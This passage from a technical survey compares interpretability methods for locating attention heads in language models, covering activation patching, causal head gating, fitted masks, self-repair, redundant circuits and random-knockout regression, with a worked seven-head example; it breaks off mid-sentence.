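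This selectivity helps isolate one step of a computation, but it requires suitable pairs of prompts. Patching a head at every position requires prompts whose tokens line up. The model should also answer both prompts correctly, since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to restore or no change to measure. Stöhr and colleagues discarded all pairs that failed this test and balanced the answers so that "left" was the clean answer half the time.

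Some datasets already contain pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. It uses the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt as the pair, and patches only as many positions as the shorter one has. When there is no contrasting pair, it recommends zero-ablation. CHG also works in these cases because it needs no matched pairs.

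Experimenters usually patch one head at a time, while CHG adjusts all gates together. As with ablation, the effects of patching components separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Experimenters can also patch a set of heads together, but they have to choose which set, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

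Unlike learning a mask, patching requires no optimisation. There is no penalty weight, starting point or random seed to choose for a fit, so repeating it on the same prompts gives essentially the same scores. An effect of 0.10 means a tenth of the gap, while a gate of 0.9 doesn't measure how much the head contributes. The experimenter influences the result mainly through the choice of prompts and score.

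### How the prompts and the score change the result

There are many ways to corrupt even a simple sentence. The table adapts Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John" and omits the words that stay the same.

| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | which names occur |
| Mary and John … Mary | the right answer's identity and position |
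| John and Mary … Mary | the right answer's identity, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | whether a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all of these properties |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a proposed circuit. To confirm a circuit, the experimenter noises everything outside it and checks that the behaviour persists. A narrow change would make this test too easy because it would barely alter most components' outputs.

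Zhang and Nanda found that whether activation patching detects a head can depend on which token is corrupted. They missed most of the three name mover heads when they changed the second occurrence of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones.

They also compared two ways of corrupting a token. One replaces it with a similar token, as in the examples above. The other adds strong random noise to the token's initial vector, which avoids writing a second prompt. When they scored the results by the probability of the right name, replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Noise detected none of the name movers and two of the steering heads.

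Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave the right name an average of 58% of their attention. Replacement preserved this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, while noise split the heads' attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the steering heads recovered the whole logit difference under replacement but only about half of it under noise, where one head that helps with the task appeared harmful. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement whenever suitable tokens are available.

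Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they scored by probability, because that score left almost no room for negative effects. In the corrupted runs, the correct name from the original prompt had an average probability of 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. The detection threshold was a drop of 2.7 points, and patching the missed head lowered the probability by 2.2. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.05% and they missed both heads with this score, but still detected them with the logit difference.

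The logit difference can also mislead when a patch damages the model in general. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so this damage can lower that probability and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately.

Later studies treat the choice of prompt pair as part of defining the task. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of corrupted prompt: one changes the correct option's symbol, and the other changes its content. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which every input has a fixed partner, so differences between entries can't come from different pairs.

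Finding a different circuit doesn't always mean that the model uses a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied the circuit-search method ACDC to a text-copying task in five sizes of Pythia model, with inputs grouped into four bands by frequency. The circuits contained different connections, but connections specific to one band transferred to the others with 81% to 97% efficiency. In all but the smallest model, connections shared by at least three bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. The paper recommends testing circuits on the other groups of inputs before concluding that each group has its own mechanism.

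### When a patch removes the problem

Even a well-matched pair of clean and corrupted prompts can give a misleading answer about what a head does. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models several worked examples of an unknown operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", including one that followed a different rule. They wanted to find the late heads that weigh the conflicting evidence and wrongly favour the minority rule. They already had clean and corrupted prompts but decided against patching.

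Suppose an early head passes on information from the faulty example. Patching in its clean output keeps the conflict from reaching the later layers, and the model answers correctly. The early head then scores high even though it plays no part in resolving conflicts. Jiao and colleagues argue that patching would systematically produce such false positives. So they measured each head's direct contribution to the logits, with and without the faulty example, which scores every head on the evidence it actually received.

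The argument is sound, although Jiao and colleagues don't report a patching experiment showing how common the false positives would be. The patching score correctly reflects the early head's effect on the answer, but it would be a mistake to treat a head's total effect as evidence of a particular role. Path patching along the direct route from a head to the output would also exclude the early head, but it would miss a head that resolves the conflict by signalling another head. CHG has a limitation similar to that of activation patching, because closing the early head would also keep the conflict from reaching the later layers.

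### Masks that choose which heads to patch

Patching and gating can be combined by letting a fitted mask select the heads to patch. In an early version of this method, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, gave each component a weight $w_h$ between 0 and 1 and replaced its output with

$$w_h\, a_h(\text{original}) + (1 - w_h)\, a_h(\text{alternate})$$

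A weight of 1 leaves the component unchanged, and a weight of 0 patches it fully. The fit adjusts the weights so that patching has the effects the researchers specify. Each specification, which they call a desideratum, consists of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer.

They were looking for the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in simple arithmetic. Suppose the original prompt sets x to 52 and y to 30 and asks for x + y. They specified two effects:

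- **Value dependence:** if the alternate prompt sets x to 21, patching should change the answer from 82 to 51.
- **Operation invariance:** if the alternate prompt asks for x − y instead, patching should leave the answer at 82.

In both cases, the loss rewards the specified answer, measured by logit difference, and penalises patching many components. The penalty is an ℓ0.5 norm, which uses square roots, so it penalises patching ten components at a strength of 0.4 more than patching four fully. A plain sum would penalise both equally. Davies and colleagues rounded the weights after the fit and report that this typically had little effect.

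The mask was fitted on 90 examples with addition and subtraction, with patching only at the final token. It selected nine attention heads and one MLP out of 1,640 components. The table gives the percent accuracy on the first digit of the answer for held-out problems.

| Specified effects | Value dependence | Operation invariance | Value dependence, multiplication | Operation invariance, addition and multiplication |
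|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 18 | 91 | 11 | 93 |
| Value dependence only | 93 | 11 | 82 | 13 |
| Both | 84 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

The mask fitted with both effects also worked on multiplication, which was not used in the fit. When Davies and colleagues specified only value dependence, the fit selected ten MLPs, mostly in late layers. These MLPs probably write the finished result, so patching them transfers the other prompt's answer regardless of why the two answers differ. Specifying the second effect as well excludes that solution and favours components that carry the variable's value.

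In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) turned to a mask because patching one head was often too weak. They studied how Llama 3.3 70B picks items from a list. A source prompt asks for the fruit in one list, and a destination prompt asks for the vehicle in another list that also contains a fruit. If a head holds the criterion "is a fruit", copying its state into the destination prompt should make the model choose the fruit there. But when they patched one head, other heads with the same function still held the old criterion, and backup mechanisms could also counteract the change.

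They patched each head's query vector, which determines what the head attends to, and left the rest of its computation alone:

$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

Fitting adjusts the mask values $m_h$ to raise the logit of the item that meets the source criterion and lower those of the other items in the destination list, with a penalty for selecting many heads. During fitting, the patch applies only at the last token, so the two lists don't have to line up.

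Sen Sharma and colleagues fitted separate masks for six tasks. For choosing an object by category, the mask selected 79 heads. Patching them made the model prefer the intended item in 86.3% of cases, while patching 79 random heads never did. To test whether the model needed the heads the masks selected, they then blocked each one from bringing information to the last token, on problems the intact model had answered correctly.

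| Task | Heads selected | Accuracy without them (%) | Accuracy without as many random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an item | 79 | 22.5 | 99.6 |
| Choose an item, multiple choice | 45 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Choose the first match | 81 | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Choose the last match | 145 | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count matches | 64 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Check whether a match exists | 21 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

The selected heads are clearly important for the first four tasks. For the task of checking whether a match exists, the fit still returned 21 heads, but the model hardly needed them, and patching them had little influence on its answers. A fit can therefore return a set of heads even when the model doesn't rely on the proposed mechanism, and only a separate test can show this.

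The masks came from prompts that put the question after the list. When the question came first, the model was equally accurate, but patching the filter heads had almost no effect. Further experiments suggest that in this case the model judges each item as it reads it and stores the result at that item's position. The filter heads are therefore the main mechanism for list selection only when the question follows the list.

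A patching mask handles interchangeable heads in the same way as a mask fitted to destroy a behaviour, and differently from CHG's removal pressure. Patching only one of two such heads leaves the other supporting the original answer, so selecting both improves the fit. The combined method therefore suits a search for all the heads that carry a piece of information. However, it still requires contrasting prompts, and the user must again choose a penalty weight and the other settings of an optimised fit.

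## Redundant heads and several sufficient circuits

A small example shows how far the verdicts of ablation, patching and a fitted mask can differ. It is an illustration, not a real model. It has seven heads, each of which outputs a single number, and its score on a task is

$$\text{score} = \max(a, b) + c\,d + k - 0.5\,e$$

The seventh head, $f$, has no effect. In the clean run all seven heads output 1, so the score is 2.5. In the corrupted run they all output 0 except $k$, which always outputs 1, so the score is 1. Heads $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable, $c$ and $d$ work only together, $k$ adds a constant, and $e$ lowers the score.

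The table shows how the score changes when an experimenter intervenes on one head. Ablation and noising start from the clean run, and denoising starts from the corrupted run. Mean-ablation uses the average over an equal mix of the two runs. The last column lists the labels from causal head gating (CHG), whose gates were trained to raise the clean score under weak pressure.

| Head | Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation | Noising | Denoising | Fitted gates |
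|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 each | one facilitating, one irrelevant, depending on the seed |
| c, d | −1 each | −0.5 each | −1 each | 0 | facilitating |
| k | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | facilitating |
| e | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | interfering |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |

No two columns match, although none contains an error. Noising and both kinds of ablation give heads a and b the same result as f, which does nothing. Denoising identifies a and b but misses c and d. Only zero-ablation and the gates detect k, because closing a gate zero-ablates the head.

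For heads a and b, the seed determines which gate is slightly more open when the pressure to remove heads begins. That gate stays open, and the other head gets the same "irrelevant" label as f.

### Labels that change between fits

CHG labels also vary a lot in real models. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in the ten fits Nam and colleagues made for each model and task. The last two columns show the range across the four Llama models.

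| Task | Average | In every seed | In at least one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 67.9 to 72.8 |
| Commonsense | 27.4 | 3.0 to 18.7 | 56.6 to 75.4 |
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 18.3 to 38.3 | 74.4 to 81.1 |

The 18.7% for commonsense comes from Llama 3.1 8B, and the other three models are all below 5%. If every fit gave the same labels, all three columns would be equal. If each fit assigned labels at random at the average rate, almost no head would be facilitating in all ten seeds, and for syntax about 95% would be facilitating in at least one. The actual results fall between these extremes, and the labels are clearly most consistent across seeds for mathematics.

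Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap. Interchangeable heads would produce this pattern, but so would less interesting causes. A head that usually scores 0.6 drops out of the "every seed" column if its score falls to 0.49 in one seed. Heads with weak effects can also end up open or closed because of random differences between batches. To show that two seeds yield two sufficient circuits, an experimenter would have to test each seed's open heads for sufficiency separately.

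Redundancy also can't explain heads that change from helpful to harmful, because a head with a substitute should switch between facilitating and irrelevant. On syntax, 51% to 59% of heads were interfering in at least one seed. In every model, this share and the share that were facilitating in at least one seed add up to more than 100%, so at least 19% to 29% of heads had both labels across seeds. This suggests that these heads help alongside some heads and interfere with others, as Nam and colleagues also conclude.

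The labels for mathematics are steadier, perhaps partly because its answers are long. Long answers give the loss more weight relative to the penalty, which weakens the pressure to close one of two similar heads.

### Self-repair after a head is removed

Removing a head can do little damage because other heads can do the same job, or because later layers compensate for the removal, which is called self-repair. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing the fall in the answer's logit with the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself added to that logit. If a head added 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

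McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the answer's logit. In the cases they examined closely, one later attention layer increased its contribution, while late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the reason models learn such backups.

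*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, removing the head raised the correct answer's logit because the later layers overcompensated.

Part of this self-repair comes from the final layer normalisation and requires no backup. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation amplifies everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, the amplification occurred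 on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean-ablation and 100% under zero-ablation. CHG's removal pressure brings many heads close to zero at once, so it could cause a lot of this amplification.

Erasure can also look like repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron isn't a backup, since it could never produce the answer by itself. If a jointly fitted mask closed a later component that erased the answer in this way, the earlier head's effect on the logit would rise from 0.3 to 1. The mask could therefore mark the head as facilitating even though it seemed minor under ablation.

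Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from responses that are already present in the intact model. They had four models judge statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their value on the original statement towards their value on its opposite. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

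$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they carry the opposite verdict. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict more as the original signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the indirect-object task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

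A straight line is good evidence against the idea that a component stays inactive until another fails. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for attention heads in general. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two groups measured different quantities.

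Compensation can also be limited. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of model compression, reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, which find information in the prompt, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly and the heads that suppress copying weakened. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained, so weakening those heads further could add little compensation.

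True backups exist, and they can be hard to detect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the right name's lead changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of single heads in the intact model. Heads a, b and f in the example have this problem under zero-ablation.

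Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about repair interfering with finding circuits, because a few heads are so much more important than the rest that partial repair doesn't hide them. They worry more about borderline heads, and about narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. The indirect-object task, which much of this literature relies on, is one of those tasks.

### AND and OR structure

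*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these patterns with three kinds of logic among components that send information to a common receiver. In an AND structure the receiver needs all of its senders, in an OR structure any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER structure each sender contributes separately. Heads c and d form an AND structure, and a and b form an OR structure.

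Chen and colleagues call a sufficient circuit "faithful" and a necessary one "complete". They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR structure. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND structure.

In the seven-head example, {a, c, d, k} and {b, c, d, k} are therefore both sufficient. Removing either {a, b, c, k} or {a, b, d, k} is enough to remove every positive contribution to the score. Including both a and b doesn't improve an objective that rewards faithfulness and small size, so a better optimiser would still leave one out.

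Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on GPT-2 small with three search methods: ACDC, a gradient estimate, and Edge Pruning, which fits a mask over connections. They ran each method with noising and with denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as ADDER. On the indirect-object task, removing one OR connection had little effect on the output, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. OR structures almost always joined components with the same function, such as several name movers, while AND structures usually joined components with different functions.

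With noising alone, ACDC and Edge Pruning, which fits a mask, tend to find just one connection from an OR structure. Which one they find depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, combining noising with denoising reduced this number by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for the gradient estimate.

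The gradient estimate misses OR connections altogether under noising, so it has few alternatives to select from. Its small reduction is therefore not a sign of quality, because a circuit can be stable from run to run when the method consistently misses the same components.

The combined approach would miss k in the example, because k's output is the same in both runs. It also requires the two circuits to be about the same size, since otherwise some ADDER connections look like AND or OR connections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as exclusive-or don't fit the scheme.

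### How many circuits can a model have?

Researchers can check every circuit in a small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. They then ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, they found 536 ways to read the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates. They call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a valid explanation, and many candidates meet them here.

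When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

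These numbers overstate how many separate mechanisms there are. A circuit counts as valid if it gives the right answers, even if it isn't minimal, so adding an idle neuron to a valid circuit produces another one. Many of the 85 circuits probably contain others in the count. It's also unclear how many valid circuits to expect in a language model, which is much larger than these networks but uses the same components for a huge number of tasks.

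Researchers can't list all the circuits of a language model, but they can look for pairs that share few connections. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a condition under which both circuits in such a pair preserve the model's accuracy. Suppose the two circuits' contributions to the logits differ by at most $\delta$. Switching from one to the other can then change the gap between two answers' logits by at most $2\delta$, so the model's answer stays the same if its logit leads all others by more than $2\delta$. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how common these pairs are.

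*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in pretrained models, alternative circuits of MLP neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. By the argument above, we would expect the opposite, because a confident model's larger lead leaves more room for error. One possible reason for the result is that a large lead takes more neurons to produce, so fewer are left to form a second group.

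Circuits can also differ for statistical reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each indirect-object prompt, and found that the effects varied across prompts. With a gradient estimate, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often larger than its mean. Two searches on different samples of prompts could therefore return different circuits even if the model had only one. To separate this sampling variation from redundancy, an experimenter can keep the prompts fixed and change only the seed.

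### Random knockouts and sparse regression

Some capabilities depend on a few heads that have no adequate substitute. Bair and colleagues developed a fast way to find them, based on compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random set of heads, set their outputs to zero, and measure the model's accuracy on the task.
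2. Repeat this with other random sets, so that each head is absent about equally often.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from which heads were absent.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The third step uses the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

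$M$ is the number of measurements and $y$ lists the measured accuracies. Each row of $\Phi$ records which heads were absent, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head $j$. The method assumes that only a few heads have large effects and that these effects are additive. It treats interactions between heads as noise.

The method's main benefit is speed. The table compares it with two slower searches in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. One-round search removes each head separately and selects the five whose removal hurts performance most. Greedy search removes the head whose loss hurts performance most, tests all the others again with that head gone, and repeats this until it has selected five. The last four columns give the change in task performance, in percentage points, after removing the five selected heads. MBPP is a programming test.

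| Search | Evaluations | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | −55.4 | −20.0 | −87.5 | −59.3 |
| One round | 1,024 | −47.9 | −17.0 | −59.9 | −43.4 |
| Random sets | 100 or 200 | −48.4 | −16.0 | −85.4 | −34.5 |

The random sets take 100 evaluations, about a fiftieth of the 5,120 that the greedy search takes, but this excludes the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 random sets at each of three removal rates, which takes 1,800 evaluations in total. That is still far fewer than the full greedy search takes, but not fewer than a single round of it.

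The heads are clearly important. Across six Llama and Qwen models, removing five selected heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K's word problems by between 22.8 and 60.5 points, while scores on general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. The selected heads also mattered beyond the dataset used to find them. In the same model, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60.2 points, and removing those found with arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points.

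Bair and colleagues also suggest that larger models concentrate capabilities in fewer heads, but their results only partly support this. In the Qwen family, removing five heads lowered the 14B model's GSM8K score less than the 3B model's, and the 3B model had the largest drop on programming.

These heads are necessary for the tasks but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, performance was poor. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures, but the result is unsurprising, because five heads can't process a word problem and write out a solution. CHG's much longer lists for mathematics include heads that do this general processing.

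The method also tends to miss heads that have substitutes. For GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B, each random set removed 2% of the heads, so any one head was removed in about two of the 100 sets. Any two heads would be removed together in 0.04 sets on average, so the data contain almost no information about pairs. In the seven-head example at the same removal rate, the expected coefficients would be about −0.98 for c and d, −1 for k, and −0.02 for a and b. The Lasso would probably set the coefficients for a and b to zero.

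Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, which, unlike theirs, estimates interactions, and the heads it selected did similar damage. But they could run only 500 evaluations over three layers, compared with 5,000 in the original ProxySPEX experiments. The comparison shows that modelling interactions is unnecessary for finding a few damaging heads, their only goal, but it doesn't show that interactions are rare.

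Even here, the exact list of heads varied. With 100 evaluations, the five selected heads included on average only a third of the top five from the one-round search. With 300, they included just over half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads cause most of the damage and the other three have much smaller effects. Many minor heads with no clear ranking are enough to produce this variation, which, unlike the variation in CHG's labels, doesn't require several circuits.

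### Finding the heads that one search misses

The simplest remedy is to fit several masks and combine them. Nam and colleagues took each head's maximum facilitation score over 10 or 20 fits to determine whether the head belonged to any sufficient circuit. In the seven-head example, the maximum recovers both a and b. Larger groups of interchangeable heads need more fits. If a group has five heads and each fit keeps one at random, the chance of missing a given head is about 11% after 10 fits and 1% after 20.

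The maximum also includes every accidental label. On syntax, it would mark around 70% of heads as facilitating, too many for the list to be very useful.

Taking the minimum instead keeps only the heads that were open in every fit, which are c, d and k in the example. If the fits sampled all the sufficient circuits and adding heads never did harm, these would be the individually necessary heads. But they may not form a working circuit, and in the example the score drops by a full point without a and b.

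Requiring agreement among, say, more than half of the seeds is a compromise that handles redundancy badly. If exactly one of heads a and b is open in each of nine fits, one must pass and the other fail, although they do the same thing. With three interchangeable heads, each would be open in about a third of the fits, and probably none would pass. Agreement is better for filtering out accidental labels than for finding complete circuits.

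Agreement across fits also does not show that a head is specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but largely because they contained the same MLP blocks as the circuits for unrelated tasks. Some attention heads are similarly general. Bair and colleagues found a head in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B whose removal lowered mathematics scores by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38. The gate on such a head should be open in every fit for almost any task.

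Greedy joint removal looks for redundancy directly. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used it to find heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. Let $\mathcal{L}(S)$ be the fall in the right answer's log-probability when all the heads in $S$ are gone. At each step, the search adds the head

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \big[\mathcal{L}(S \cup \{h\}) - \mathcal{L}(S)\big]$$

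The procedure stops after ten heads, or when the next head would add less than 5% of the first head's effect. Earlier heads stay removed, so the procedure can detect a backup head's importance once the head it backs up is gone.

In five models, this search produced sets of ten heads that shared only three to five heads with a list of 20 chosen by testing heads one at a time, but did as much damage. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was 0.12 to 0.20. These scores are low partly because a set of ten heads can't score above 0.5 against a list of 20. Kadir and colleagues ran each search once, so some of the difference could be noise.

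The greedy search can miss heads that fully back each other up, as the seven-head example shows. It first removes c, d or k. Once c is gone, d no longer matters, so the search removes k and stops. It never reaches a or b, because removing either one alone has no effect and the search looks only one step ahead. It works when redundancy is partial, so that the first head removed has some effect of its own. Kadir and colleagues also limited the search to the 30 heads with the largest individual effects, which could exclude a dormant backup. The greedy results of Bair and colleagues suggest that partial redundancy is common enough to matter. Retesting after each removal raised the damage from 59.9 to 87.5 points on swearing, though only from 47.9 to 55.4 on GSM8K.

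Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, avoids the blind spot if the experimenter already knows part of the circuit. It removes a known set $S$ and measures how much the effect of every other head grows:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. With $S$ = {a}, head b's effect grows from 0 to 1 and no other head's effect changes. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining heads by this score. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed,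 not just on how much the model is damaged.

The table summarises which heads each remedy would list as supporting the score in the seven-head example.

| Remedy | Heads listed | Heads missed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over fits | a, b, c, d, k | none |
| Minimum over fits | c, d, k | a, b |
| More than half of an odd number of fits | c, d, k and one of a, b | the other of a, b |
| Greedy joint removal | k and one of c, d | a, b and the other of c, d |
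| Noising with denoising | a, b, c, d | k |
| Conditional co-ablation after removing a | b | c, d, k |

The maximum does best here because the example has no noise. In a real model, several fits can supply candidates for a more direct test. If two heads are each open in about half of the fits but never in the same one, they may be substitutes. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated heads would show it by chance about 6% of the time in ten fits, and a model with 1,024 heads has more than half a million pairs. Removing the two heads from the intact model, first separately and then together, would show in most cases whether they are substitutes. If they are, and no other head backs them up, only removing both should seriously reduce performance.

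## Measured agreement between masks, ablation and patching

In the seven-head example, every method gives a different result. The methods could agree more on real models, because a head with a large effect and no substitute should stand out under any of them. Most experiments that check this compare masks, ablation and patching two at a time.

### Closing heads inside a fitted mask

A causal head gating (CHG) label predicts how removing the head will affect task performance. Nam and colleagues tested these predictions on all four of their Llama models and all three tasks. They ranked the heads by one of the three scores, set the gates of the top-ranked heads to 1 and then to 0, and compared the log-probability of the target text. They added one head at a time, up to 50.

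The results matched the labels. Closing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, and closing irrelevant heads barely changed it. Closing interfering heads in ranked order raised it until no heads that actually interfered were left.

All other gates kept their G+ values, so the experiment did not remove heads from the intact model. Nam and colleagues preferred G+ to G− because it keeps more heads open. Using G+ values makes the test nearly circular for interfering heads, because a low gate in G+ already means that opening the head, with the other gates at those values, makes the target text less probable.

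The result for facilitating heads is more informative because their scores come from G−, where many more heads are closed. A head that is needed in G− can be replaceable in G+. In the seven-head example, this happens to head a because its substitute b is open again in G+. The measured drop in log-probability shows that the top-ranked heads are not all like head a.

The test covers only the top of each ranking. Fifty heads are 5% to 10% of the heads in these models, whereas a quarter to a half of all heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5. Nam and colleagues don't report using separate prompts for the test. A mask with one number per head can memorise little of a large dataset, but the risk of memorisation is greater with a small dataset, such as the sets of at most 40 questions that Ren and colleagues used.

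*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives requirements for interpreting the removal of a single head. The code must remove only that head, and the score must be continuous and not already at its limit. Removing the head must also have a larger effect than removing matched control heads, on prompts that were not used to choose the head.

Ablation code must zero a head's output before the output matrix mixes the heads together, but a natural way to write it zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the mixing. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Some disagreements between published ablations and other methods could therefore be due to programming errors.

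CHG places its gates before the output matrix and uses log-probability, a continuous score. However, its ablation test lacks matched controls. The irrelevant heads serve as a partial control, since closing up to 50 of them changed little, but they may be in different layers from the facilitating heads.

### Facilitating heads and the heads that patching finds

Nam and colleagues also repeated two published searches that used causal mediation analysis and compared the results with CHG scores. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, which has 672 heads.

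One search was for function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. For the six word-pair tasks from contrastive CHG, the researchers corrupted each prompt by shuffling the answers among its ten examples. They then patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run and measured how far the right answer recovered. A head counted as mediating if its effect was at least three standard deviations above the mean.

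The other search was for heads that handle abstract rules. In "flow^Started^flow", the words follow the rule ABA, and the model must apply the same rule to new words. According to the earlier work, abstraction heads convert words into the symbols A and B, induction heads predict the missing symbol, and retrieval heads fetch the word it stands for. To find these heads, the researchers made pairs of prompts that either assigned the same word to the other symbol or swapped the words and kept the rule. They then patched heads at the relevant token positions. A head counted as mediating if patching it changed the rule or the word as the hypothesis predicted and the effect was statistically significant.

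They compared the facilitation scores $f$ of mediating heads with those of all other heads using a t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

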